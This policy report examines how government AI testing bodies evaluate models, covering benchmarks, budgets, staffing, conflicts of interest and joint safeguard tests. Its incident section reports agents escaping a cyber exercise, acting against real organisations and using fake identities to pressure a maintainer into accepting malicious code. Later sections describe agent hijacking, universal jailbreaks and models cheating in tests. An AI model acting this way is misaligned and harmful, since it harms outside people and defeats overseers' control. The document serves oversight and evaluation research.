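The eight-month figure depends on how CAISI weights the five fields it tested. They count equally, so cyber and abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek was far behind, make up two fifths of the total even though it took only one benchmark in each. CAISI also ran only part of the cyber benchmark on DeepSeek and estimated the overall score from that. AISI looked at cyber alone and found a smaller gap. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, that on 70 narrow cyber tests the recent open models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed like closed models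 released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Both governments found that open models trail closed ones, but their results give different estimates of how long it will be before anyone can download a model as good at hacking as today's best.

CAISI's scores may also understate what the models can do. On its cyber and software benchmarks, CAISI allowed at most one million tokens (weighted by type) per task, a limit better suited to ranking models than to testing whether they are dangerous. It also acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

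CAISI's findings are also open to a political objection, because its parent department promotes American industry and has an obvious interest in results that favor American models. When CAISI released the 2025 results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation also counted how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's inaccurate claims. However, CAISI has also published less convenient findings. After reporting in 2025 that one American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best at similar performance, it found in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. The jailbreak figures are large but matter less than they appear to, because anyone running an open-weight model can get round its safeguards, as CAISI noted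 when it assessed GLM-5.2.

CAISI had the complete access it needed for white-box tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its evaluation reports no fine-tuning and no work with activations. It is essentially a black-box test, which is enough to rank a model. Still, money and staff may be tighter limits than access. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), CAISI's successor gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

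The joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 was less independent, because Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The model finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. It scored 32.2% on the Chrome flaws, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI planned to run its usual comparison with closed models once it could download Kimi K3.

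By testing open models, governments learn how to host, run and score a large model, and they measure dangers that a developer cannot remove by withdrawing the model. These tests do not show what the newest closed models can do. If open models continue to trail closed ones by four to eight months, tests of closed models give some warning of what open models will soon be able to do, which is another reason for governments to want access to both.

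### Guidance on benchmark practice

CAISI has also written guidance for other testers. On 30 January 2026 it published a first draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March, and no final version seems to have appeared by December.

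Government staff wrote the draft, drawing partly on what CAISI learned while evaluating models with leading American AI organisations.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew attention to how reliably agents perform, which an average score can hide.

A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, covers statistics. The simplest benchmark result, the share of correct answers, describes performance on those particular questions, but readers usually want to know how the model would do on similar ones. If GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions are a random sample of possible questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so the one-point difference between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 means very little. NIST proposes generalised linear mixed models, which estimate how hard each question is and separate the different sources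 of variation in the scores. CAISI's combined scale uses a closely related method. NIST says that its approach often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and demonstrated this on 22 frontier models using only ordinary API access.

Other public work is at an earlier stage. NIST opened NIST AI 200-2, a wider draft framework for testing, to comments from August to October 2026 (NIST, 2026). It has also started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

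Guidance of this kind helps most with routine work. The document from NAAIMES, the international network, doesn't cover how to build an evaluation, interpret the results or attack safeguards. For problems specific to testing agents, it refers readers to the NIST draft, a METR protocol and other sources. Much of the difficulty in Zero Energy came from the topics the document leaves out.

### What governments know that companies do not

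Companies can hire biologists and hackers, but they cannot freely obtain state secrets. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret unless the government declassifies it, and people without clearance may not receive it. A developer can ask its model about these weapons, but without the secret information it may be unable to tell a dangerous correct answer from a confident wrong one. Grading an answer requires knowing whether it is correct and whether it supplies a step that has stopped people from building a weapon.

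Intelligence agencies may similarly know why particular biological and chemical weapons programmes failed. In cyber, agencies know about some undisclosed flaws and the methods of hostile states. Even the list of questions can be sensitive, because it reveals what a government worries about. A company therefore cannot write or grade some of these tests alone. The AI Action Plan assigns NIST to build and maintain national security evaluations, as NIST (2026) set out in March.

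Industry can develop useful tests with expertise that is not secret. DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with the American centre, has 600 questions chosen by experts and reviewed by evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge. FedScoop reports that the best models got about 67% of them right. The questions cover chemistry with both good and bad uses, so the test can measure a model's knowledge of useful chemistry. Judging whether that knowledge would be enough to complete a particular weapon may take someone with a security clearance.

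Developers also have knowledge of attackers that an intelligence agency may lack, because they can see how criminals try to misuse their services. A serious drawback of classified tests is that outside scientists cannot check the questions, the grading or the conclusion. Most of the public evidence that governments can test well, including The Last Ones and PortBench, comes from work that did not depend on weapons secrets.

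### Accidents during tests

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been running seven models on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, with 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

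Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The conditions were unusual, and the runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. These figures are therefore not reliable estimates of the models' normal rates of misconduct.

AISI was responsible for those conditions. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, had switched off the developers' cyber filters, and had not told the agents to stay away from outsiders. In some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the agents, and the activity went on from 25 to 28 July. AISI says it had considered the risk of open internet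 access acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

Private testers had made comparable mistakes. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests, which it had arranged privately with the security firm Irregular. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes how the firm scores the difficulty of entire attack operations. OpenAI's models had also escaped from one of its own tests and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the companies' admissions were a stunt to advertise powerful products. AISI's own account is harder to dismiss as advertising because AISI has no model to sell.

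Containing a capable agent is a separate skill from designing a good test for it, and in this case governments could not simply have copied the companies. AISI is now adding tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also plans to have METR review the incident. The controls may make some tests less realistic, since a human attacker can use the whole internet and an agent may fail only because it lacks the right tools. AISI had a security team that noticed the traffic and staff who could read through 122 runs afterwards. A smaller institute can download Inspect for free but would have to hire people to do that work.

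## Hiring and keeping people who can test frontier models

Testing a frontier model takes several skills that few people combine. Elicitation largely means reading failed runs to work out whether the model or the set-up was at fault. Agent engineers build the harnesses and simulated networks and keep hundreds of long runs going. Interpretability researchers work with activations and probes. In biology, chemistry and cyber, testers need enough knowledge of the field to grade an answer and enough machine learning to question a score. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six small teams that cover most of this work, with staff ranging from software engineers to biosecurity experts. None of the descriptions mentions interpretability, which fits the centre's practice of testing even open models without examining their internals.

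Only some of these skills are concentrated among developers. Few people elsewhere have fine-tuned a leading model to test its worst-case behaviour, or practised elicitation on a model that nobody else has used. Interpretability skills are more widespread because academics can study models with public weights. Security firms employ people who can build cyber tests, and national laboratories employ weapons specialists. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, therefore expects the American centre to develop chemical, biological and nuclear tests with other agencies. It would assign few staff to tests of general ability because industry is already good at those.

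Most of the specialists work outside government. The Institute for Law & AI interviewed people in government, companies, universities and nonprofits for *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025). It found small, overstretched teams in a few federal agencies, while the leading developers employed hundreds of safety and security researchers. Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, blame a lack of staff and technical capacity for the government's failure to foresee trends such as AI's growing demand for energy. They think a small team of informed analysts could have foreseen them, which may be true, but testing takes more people than forecasting.

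### What the budgets pay for

An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026 put the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The Institute for Progress gives $15 million for fiscal 2026, which includes half of a $10 million loan that the centre was to spend over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Both figures could be right, because fiscal 2026 ended in September, before the Associated Press report. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, but the Associated Press still reported $10 million five weeks into that year.

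The Institute for Progress estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the AI Action Plan asks of it. To get this figure, it sorted the tasks into four groups and estimated how many staff each group would need, based on conversations with leading evaluation organisations and staffing levels at AISI and similar bodies. It then assumed a salary of $195,200 for every post, or about $350,000 with other costs included.

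| Work | Annual cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Bringing frontier expertise into government | 3.5 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | 10.2 |
| Leadership, support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | About 32 |
| Total | 84 |

Nearly all of this would pay for staff, with about $6 million for computing. At $350,000 per person, the first four rows would pay for roughly 150 staff. The current $10 million would pay for fewer than 30, even if the centre bought no computing. AISI had more than 30 technical staff early on, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, calls the institute the largest and best-funded team in the world working on the risks of advanced AI.

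The Institute for Progress's $84 million figure assumes that finished tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", which would free the engineers who built them for other work. That assumption looks wrong, because models solved Zero Energy sooner than AISI had predicted. If a centre has to keep replacing its tests, it cannot release the people who write them. The single salary rate also understates the cost of senior engineers, as the institute acknowledges, though it overstates the cost of administrators.

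But the $84 million also covers a good deal besides testing, such as representing the US in international standards bodies. The think tank estimates that a smaller centre, which would run basic evaluations and write basic standards, would cost $26 million. The White House's request for 2027 would just about pay for that.

### Pay, delays and clearances

NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advertised a research post at the centre in December 2025 for $120,579 to $195,200. Two months later, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) offered $121,785 to $197,200. The top of each range was that year's ceiling on ordinary federal pay. Anthropic's 2025 advertisements for research engineers offered salaries above $300,000, not counting shares. NIST can exceed the ceiling for some senior scientists, and the Institute for Progress thinks it will have to do so for team leaders.

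AISI pays technical staff more than the civil service scale allows by adding a "technical talent allowance" to their base salary. Its 2025 advertisements offered the most senior technical staff £145,000, with the allowance making up more than half of that. This is close to the American pay ceiling but far below what the companies pay. AISI's advantage over its American counterpart is therefore mainly that it can afford many more people, rather than higher pay for each.

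Federal hiring in the United States is also slow. Even the faster procedures routinely take three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge candidates. Someone who applied for a testing job when OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to its first partners in June 2026 could still have been waiting when GPT-6 Astra followed in September.

The centre has recruited under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip the usual ranking of candidates when it has "a severe shortage" of them. The appointment can last up to four years, but NIST warns that a recruit may have to serve a one-year trial and will then lose the post unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them is in the public interest.

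Security clearances add another delay. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material can take six months to over a year. Past drug use may disqualify people or deter them from applying. Only US citizens can get these clearances, which excludes many AI experts who live in America. The centre requires all its employees to be US citizens, including those who never handle classified information.

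AISI sets vetting requirements job by job, and some jobs need no vetting. According to AISI, the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. AISI can therefore assign a recent immigrant to an unclassified test and leave weapons questions to colleagues with clearance.

On 30 September 2026, the last day to apply to AISI's misuse team, the American centre said on its careers page that none of its six teams was hiring. (AISI's list of technical vacancies is sometimes empty too.) NIST gives no reason, though a shortage of money would explain it. Raising the pay ceiling would not help much while the centre has no vacancies.

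### The directors who left in 2026

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, had the experience that the centre finds hardest to recruit, but he lasted less than a week as director in April 2026. The Commerce Department chose someone else while he was still onboarding, and an official said only that the department had "decided to move in a different direction", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

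The Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realising that he used to work for Anthropic, an account that MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the company was in a dispute with the administration at the time. The department's statement does not explain the change of direction, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the Post's account.

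His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks, which partly supports this. But Commerce had introduced Fall in April as "the next Director", and it had no successor ready when he left. It expected to name one within weeks, but in November Raman was still filling in, and the administration had given no other reason for Fall's departure.

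The centre may also have lost senior staff below the director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

If the Post is right about Burns, his removal will make it harder to recruit from developers. A researcher would have to give up shares and a large part of their salary for a government job that they could lose because of where they used to work. The centre would then have to train more of its own experts, which takes time and steady leadership.

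### Borrowing people

A government that cannot hire enough specialists can borrow them from other employers. These arrangements differ in who pays the specialists, what they are allowed to see and where they work next.

| Route | Who pays | What the person may see | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire from a company | Government | Whatever the job requires, including secrets if cleared | May return to industry, within the rules on later employment |
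| Secondment from a university or nonprofit | Government and home employer can share the cost | What the assignment and clearance allow | Returns to the home employer |
| US Tech Force | Government | What the host agency and clearance allow | Can seek work with partner companies after about two years |
| Proposed reserve corps | Government | Material for crisis work, with clearance arranged in advance | Returns to a protected job |
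| Contractor or federally funded research centre | Government, through a contract | What the contract and clearance allow | Stays with the contractor |

American secondments use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which excludes for-profit companies. An agency could in principle borrow a tester from the nonprofit METR under the act, but not one from OpenAI. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that Congress open the act to companies, with safeguards against undue influence. Agencies can already appoint company staff as consultants, but consultants may not do work that regular employees do, which seems to rule out much routine testing. Schedule A appointments allow a wider range of work but offer no way to share the cost with the home employer.

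The US Tech Force, which the federal personnel office announced in December 2025, recruits mainly early-career technologists for two-year posts across government. They could help with software and infrastructure immediately. Few will have tested a frontier model, but two years is long enough to learn if their agency gets models to test.

The Institute for Law & AI proposes a reserve corps for emergencies, made up of specialists from companies, universities and nonprofits. The government would vet and clear them in advance, train them together and call them up in a crisis, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. They would serve as special government employees, who are limited to 130 days that need not be consecutive. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, spread his days out, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026).

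A typical METR evaluation takes one or two weeks, so a reservist could work on several in 130 days. That limit would also cover most of the five months AISI spent building Zero Energy. Without advance vetting, however, a reservist could wait longer for a clearance than they are allowed to serve. The proposal's main weakness is that the companies may need the same people. If a developer's model caused the crisis, its best engineers would be busy at work, and the institute expects employers to resist lending staff at such a time. A reserve also cannot replace the permanent staff who write tests before anything goes wrong. The institute intends it to supplement them, because it thinks the government could not afford to keep hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries.

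The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded research centre under the Commerce Department. Staff at these centres work for the contractor that runs them, so ordinary federal pay scales do not apply. This would ease the pay problem without putting company employees in charge of tests, but the government would still need its own experts to judge the contractor's work.

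### Conflicts of interest

A former OpenAI researcher who tests OpenAI's models may own shares that would lose value if a bad result delayed a launch. Federal law generally bars officials from taking part in matters that affect their financial interests. The centre's technical staff must also disclose their finances when they join and every year afterwards, but these disclosures are confidential.

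The usual remedy is divestment, or selling the shares, which is a lot to ask of someone who is joining for a few months. People who leave a company early may have nothing to sell. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and said that staff there must stay for six before their shares vest, or become theirs to keep, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). But if the shares of someone on leave from a developer keep vesting, their stake grows while they are testing.

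Recusal keeps officials away from work that involves a former employer, and therefore from the models they know best. It may also not go far enough, because someone with OpenAI shares could gain from a damaging report on Google. But if the American centre barred its recruits from testing models from both their old company and its rivals, they would have few frontier models left to test.

A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. The former employee could suggest harness settings and prompts but not interpret the results or write the report, where a biased judgement could change the conclusion. Colleagues would run the suggested set-ups alongside their own and report the highest valid score, so bad advice might waste time but could not directly lower the score.

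The hope of going back to a developer is harder to deal with. A tester on $197,200 who expects to earn far more at a developer in two years has a reason not to make enemies there, and a disclosure form would not reveal that expectation. A cooling-off period, during which a former official may not join a company they have tested, delays that reward but also makes the government job less attractive. Two years at the top of the pay band followed by a year without work would average about $131,000 a year. The government could pay people during the cooling-off period, or apply it only to those who had led a test of the company they want to join.

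These measures do not affect loyalty or hostility to former colleagues. Coxon told Axios that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, but he had resigned with a public warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Someone in his position would pass a financial check and still bring strong opinions to a test. The best protection is to leave less room for personal judgement. CAISI did this by choosing its DeepSeek benchmarks in advance, and a team can go further by fixing the scoring rules before a run and having people with different backgrounds read the transcripts.

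No public case seems to show a former industry employee skewing a government test, but this is only mildly reassuring while the American centre publishes no model reports. Still, the known risk of having too few skilled testers seems greater than the risk of bias among testers from industry, as long as they do not decide the result alone.

### How quickly knowledge goes out of date

The Institute for Law & AI argues that AI changes so quickly that the most current expertise usually belongs to people working at the frontier. Nobody seems to have measured how fast a person's knowledge becomes outdated after they leave a developer, but some kinds of knowledge clearly last longer than others.

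Knowledge about a particular model goes out of date soonest. Knowing how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves with a certain tool may be of little use two models later. Some technical lessons still apply to later models, though. Preserving the model's reasoning between moves helped both Sol and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, so a tester who had left OpenAI in July knowing this would have known what to try in September. Habits such as reading transcripts and checking the harness for faults before attributing a failure to the model should stay useful for years.

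Recruits can also keep learning after they join a testing body, because each evaluation gives staff practice, sometimes on a model that the public has not seen. Testers who regularly get new models can keep their skills current without going back to industry, so access partly substitutes for hiring from developers. If access were interrupted for a long time, a testing body would miss results and also lose some of its expertise.

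### What AI tools can take over

AI tools can already do part of the testers' work. AISI's testers used Codex to automate a jailbreak, and models can also write harness code, draft tasks and read transcripts. Help with transcripts is important because, according to the Institute for Progress, evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem properly.

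Suppose a test has 1,000 runs and the model cheats in 100 of them. If a tool catches 95% of the cheating and wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs, people would have to check only 140 runs, but they would miss five in which the model cheated. Five missed runs would hardly matter in a test with hundreds of easy tasks, but they could change the result of a test with a few hard tasks, such as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. People would also have to check a sample of the runs that the tool had passed to know its error rate.

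A government that uses a developer's model to check that developer's other models becomes dependent on the developer. The models may share blind spots, and the company could change or withdraw the tool. The government can reduce this risk by using tools from several companies, or by running a model with public weights on its own computers. The second option also suits classified tests.

So far the tools save the most effort in running tests and sorting the output, where the shortage of expertise was already smallest. They help less with deciding whether a simulated network resembles a real one, or whether an answer would help someone build a weapon. Tests also become too easy sooner as models get stronger, so testers will spend some of the time they save on building new ones. A body with 30 staff could use these tools to test more models, but it would still need people who can tell when the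 tools are wrong.

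## How governments and companies develop tests together

A testing body that cannot hire all the people it needs can build a test with a company. How much independence it gives up depends on who chooses the harm to test for, writes the tasks, sets the scoring, holds the questions, runs the models and controls the results.

### DualChem

In February 2025 Scale AI signed a cooperative research and development agreement with the American testing centre that is now CAISSI. Such agreements let a federal agency and a company do research together. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company asked which area of national security to begin with and the government chose chemistry. Scale knew how to build tests, while the government knew more about the risks and could bring the right people together. Scale and the centre published DualChem 20 months later. AISI built the network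 for Zero Energy in five months, but this is not quite a fair comparison because the 20 months are counted from the announcement of the partnership.

Earlier chemistry tests mostly used openly harmful requests. DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could help either an honest chemist or a poisoner, on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the 600 questions. They generally got about 50% right, and the best got about 67%. The margin of error on each figure is about four percentage points, so the gap between them is real. The test still has room to measure better models, but that may not last. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in the equivalent biology tests no longer reveal anything new about the latest models.

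Scale also looked at how models handle ambiguous requests. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was differed a good deal from the experts', and the models usually answered even the questions they had flagged. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a set of chemistry tests that the private laboratory onepot AI evidently developed without a government partner, found similar inconsistency. Many models either refused a wide range of harmless chemistry or were permissive about controlled substances.

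Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to know how much "uplift" a novice could get from a model, meaning help beyond what the person already knows. A model's score cannot measure that. In biology, other researchers at Scale (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, because good benchmark scores had left it unclear whether the models helped anyone. DualChem's 67% measures how much relevant chemistry a model knows. Testing whether novices could use that knowledge would require observing them as they work with the model.

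Scale has no frontier models of its own to protect in the results, but it earns money from companies that build them. In *Reliable AI Systems for Critical Decisions*, Scale claims to serve 90% of the leading builders of generative models and lists Meta as a customer. Meta also bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, four months after the government partnership was announced, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Nothing suggests that Meta influenced DualChem, but Meta builds frontier models and owns a large share of the government's partner for testing them.

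Scale's main business is selling training data, so people who know what DualChem tests could also write chemistry examples for a developer's next model. That model's score could then rise without anyone leaking a question. The government could reduce this risk by requiring Scale to use separate teams for the test and the training data.

A developer working alone faces fewer checks. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes MedChemBench, a medicinal chemistry test that the company wrote from 117 papers and patents. OpenAI chose the subject and scoring, tested 11 of its own models and announced a top score of 84.5%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026), the company cannot rule out that its models had already seen the published sources. For DualChem, the government chose the subject, and Scale says it made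 sure the models had never seen the questions.

Fenkell says Scale could repeat the process in any field and so provide "a true governmentwide testing capacity". *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that the company has already done something similar for Singapore, in a project that tested 19 models on 1,860 legal scenarios. But much of the governmentwide capacity would belong to Scale. If the partnership ended, the American centre might keep the questions but lose the people who could write new ones when the old ones became too easy for newer models.

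### The nuclear classifier

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment for dangerous nuclear knowledge. Anthropic and the NNSA then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. They needed a test to find out whether this safeguard worked, but each had information it could not give the other.

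The NNSA had to protect classified information, including some of what it knows about how people build weapons, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. The NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs that was safe to share with Anthropic's staff, who turned it into a classifier. Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate more than 300 artificial ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly. Anthropic then made improvements and repeated the process.

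The NNSA's check was probably the most valuable part of the test, because Anthropic could have written thousands of prompts without knowing which ones would worry a weapons designer. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous requests in 12 scientific disciplines, argues that automated judges lack expertise in such subjects and rely on superficial cues.

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. All the mistakes were missed harmful prompts, which made up 3.8% of the whole set and 5.2% of the harmful part. Harmful prompts were therefore about 73% of the set (3.8 divided by 5.2), which leaves around 80 harmless prompts if the total was just over 300. With no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies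 to clean test results.

Even a much lower rate of false alarms would matter in real use, where almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 such conversations are harmful. A classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. After deploying the classifier, Anthropic found false alarms, including conversations about news from the Middle East. Another tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless.

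Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught prompts from its own testers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial prompts, although the testers were deliberately writing suspicious requests.

The 94.8% is harder to interpret, because Anthropic changed the classifier after each round. Anthropic does not say whether the last round used new prompts. If it didn't, the figure partly reflects how well the classifier had adapted to the old ones. The two sides also did not publish a required detection rate beforehand, and Anthropic itself concluded that the classifier "appears to strike the right balance". The NNSA could have made the result much more convincing by writing a final set of prompts that Anthropic never saw, running them in a secure facility and telling the company only the score.

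Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported the classifier on 21 August 2025. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. A forum like this can save a government agency from explaining the same method to each company. It can also help companies test their safeguards in the same way, so that officials can compare results. But its members are developers, who have little reason to agree on a method that would embarrass most of them. The same concern applies to the Appia Foundation. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the foundation, which the company helped to found to turn international standards into detailed specifications for assessing AI. Governments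 can use methods from such groups, but should first check that they catch known failures.

### Repairing safeguards together

When the US centre signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, NIST said it planned to work with AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The companies described some of the results in September 2025.

In July of that year CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. Early access had helped its testers learn how the system worked, and they attacked it after its release. They found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, but combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent to create an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the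 flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

From May until the release of GPT-5 in August, AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, models that did not refuse requests, and access to the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers.

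Anthropic had a similar arrangement for its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that protect Claude against jailbreaks. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says government testers received versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on a less protected version, then refine it against stronger ones, and they could see the classifiers' scores. The teams were in contact every day during the busiest periods. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses the testers found, but one universal jailbreak led it to redesign its safeguards.

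OpenAI reports that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. A universal attack then required sophisticated methods, and developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker. AISI's experts still found another universal jailbreak when they tested a later model, GPT-5.5.

Most of these details come from the companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had received the access it needed, including private tools, and referred readers to the two companies' posts for the findings. NIST did the same. The companies had no reason to make up flaws in their own products, but they could choose which flaws to describe and had reason to prefer those they had already fixed.

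AISI has tested Google DeepMind's models since 2023, and in December 2025 the two agreed to share models, data and ideas for research. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists three research subjects: monitoring a model's chain of thought, models that affect people's wellbeing even while following instructions correctly, and AI's effects on the economy. In the economic research, models will attempt simulated work tasks that experts score and check. The chain-of-thought research could make tests for dangerous capabilities more reliable, but none of the three subjects is itself a dangerous capability such as hacking or weapons development.

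The research agreement is part of a wider deal, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which covers the use of AI in Britain as well as its security. Fortune (2025) reports that the company will explore a version of its Gemini model for England's national curriculum, and that officials are trying out a Gemini tool that converts old planning documents in 40 seconds instead of two hours. OpenAI and Microsoft also back AISI's Alignment Project, a research programme on keeping AI controllable, according to Security on Screen's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A government that relies on a company for research and public services has more to lose by offending it, although none of this prevents AISI from publishing unfavourable results.

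| | DualChem | Nuclear classifier | Safeguard tests with OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the harm? | Government | NNSA and Anthropic | Governments and companies |
| Who wrote the tasks? | Scale, working with the centre | Anthropic, from NNSA examples | Government testers |
| Who set the scoring? | Scale, working with the centre | Anthropic, with NNSA checking the labels | Largely the companies, through their policies |
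| Who holds the questions or attacks? | Scale, and presumably the centre | Anthropic and the NNSA | Both sides |
| Who ran the models? | Scale | Anthropic | AISI and CAISI |
| Who published the results? | Scale | Anthropic | The companies |

### What the government needs from the developer

People usually defend joint work by saying that it produces more realistic tasks, a correct set-up and quick repairs. Realistic tasks require knowledge of the harm, and the model's developer is rarely the best source of it. The NNSA supplied that knowledge for the classifier, and SpecterOps supplied some of it for Zero Energy. A government can often get this help from a partner whose own models are not being tested.

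The developer has more to offer on the set-up, since a poor harness can hide much of a model's ability. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, quote Anthropic's reaction to an early audit by the group now called METR. After reading the final report, Anthropic realised it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their models, but argue that developers could give evaluators more access and information instead of seeing the test. Evaluators might then spend time rediscovering what the company already knew, but they would keep more of their independence. A government can reduce this repeated work by giving the developer a few practice tasks that resemble the real ones and asking it to find faults in the set-up.

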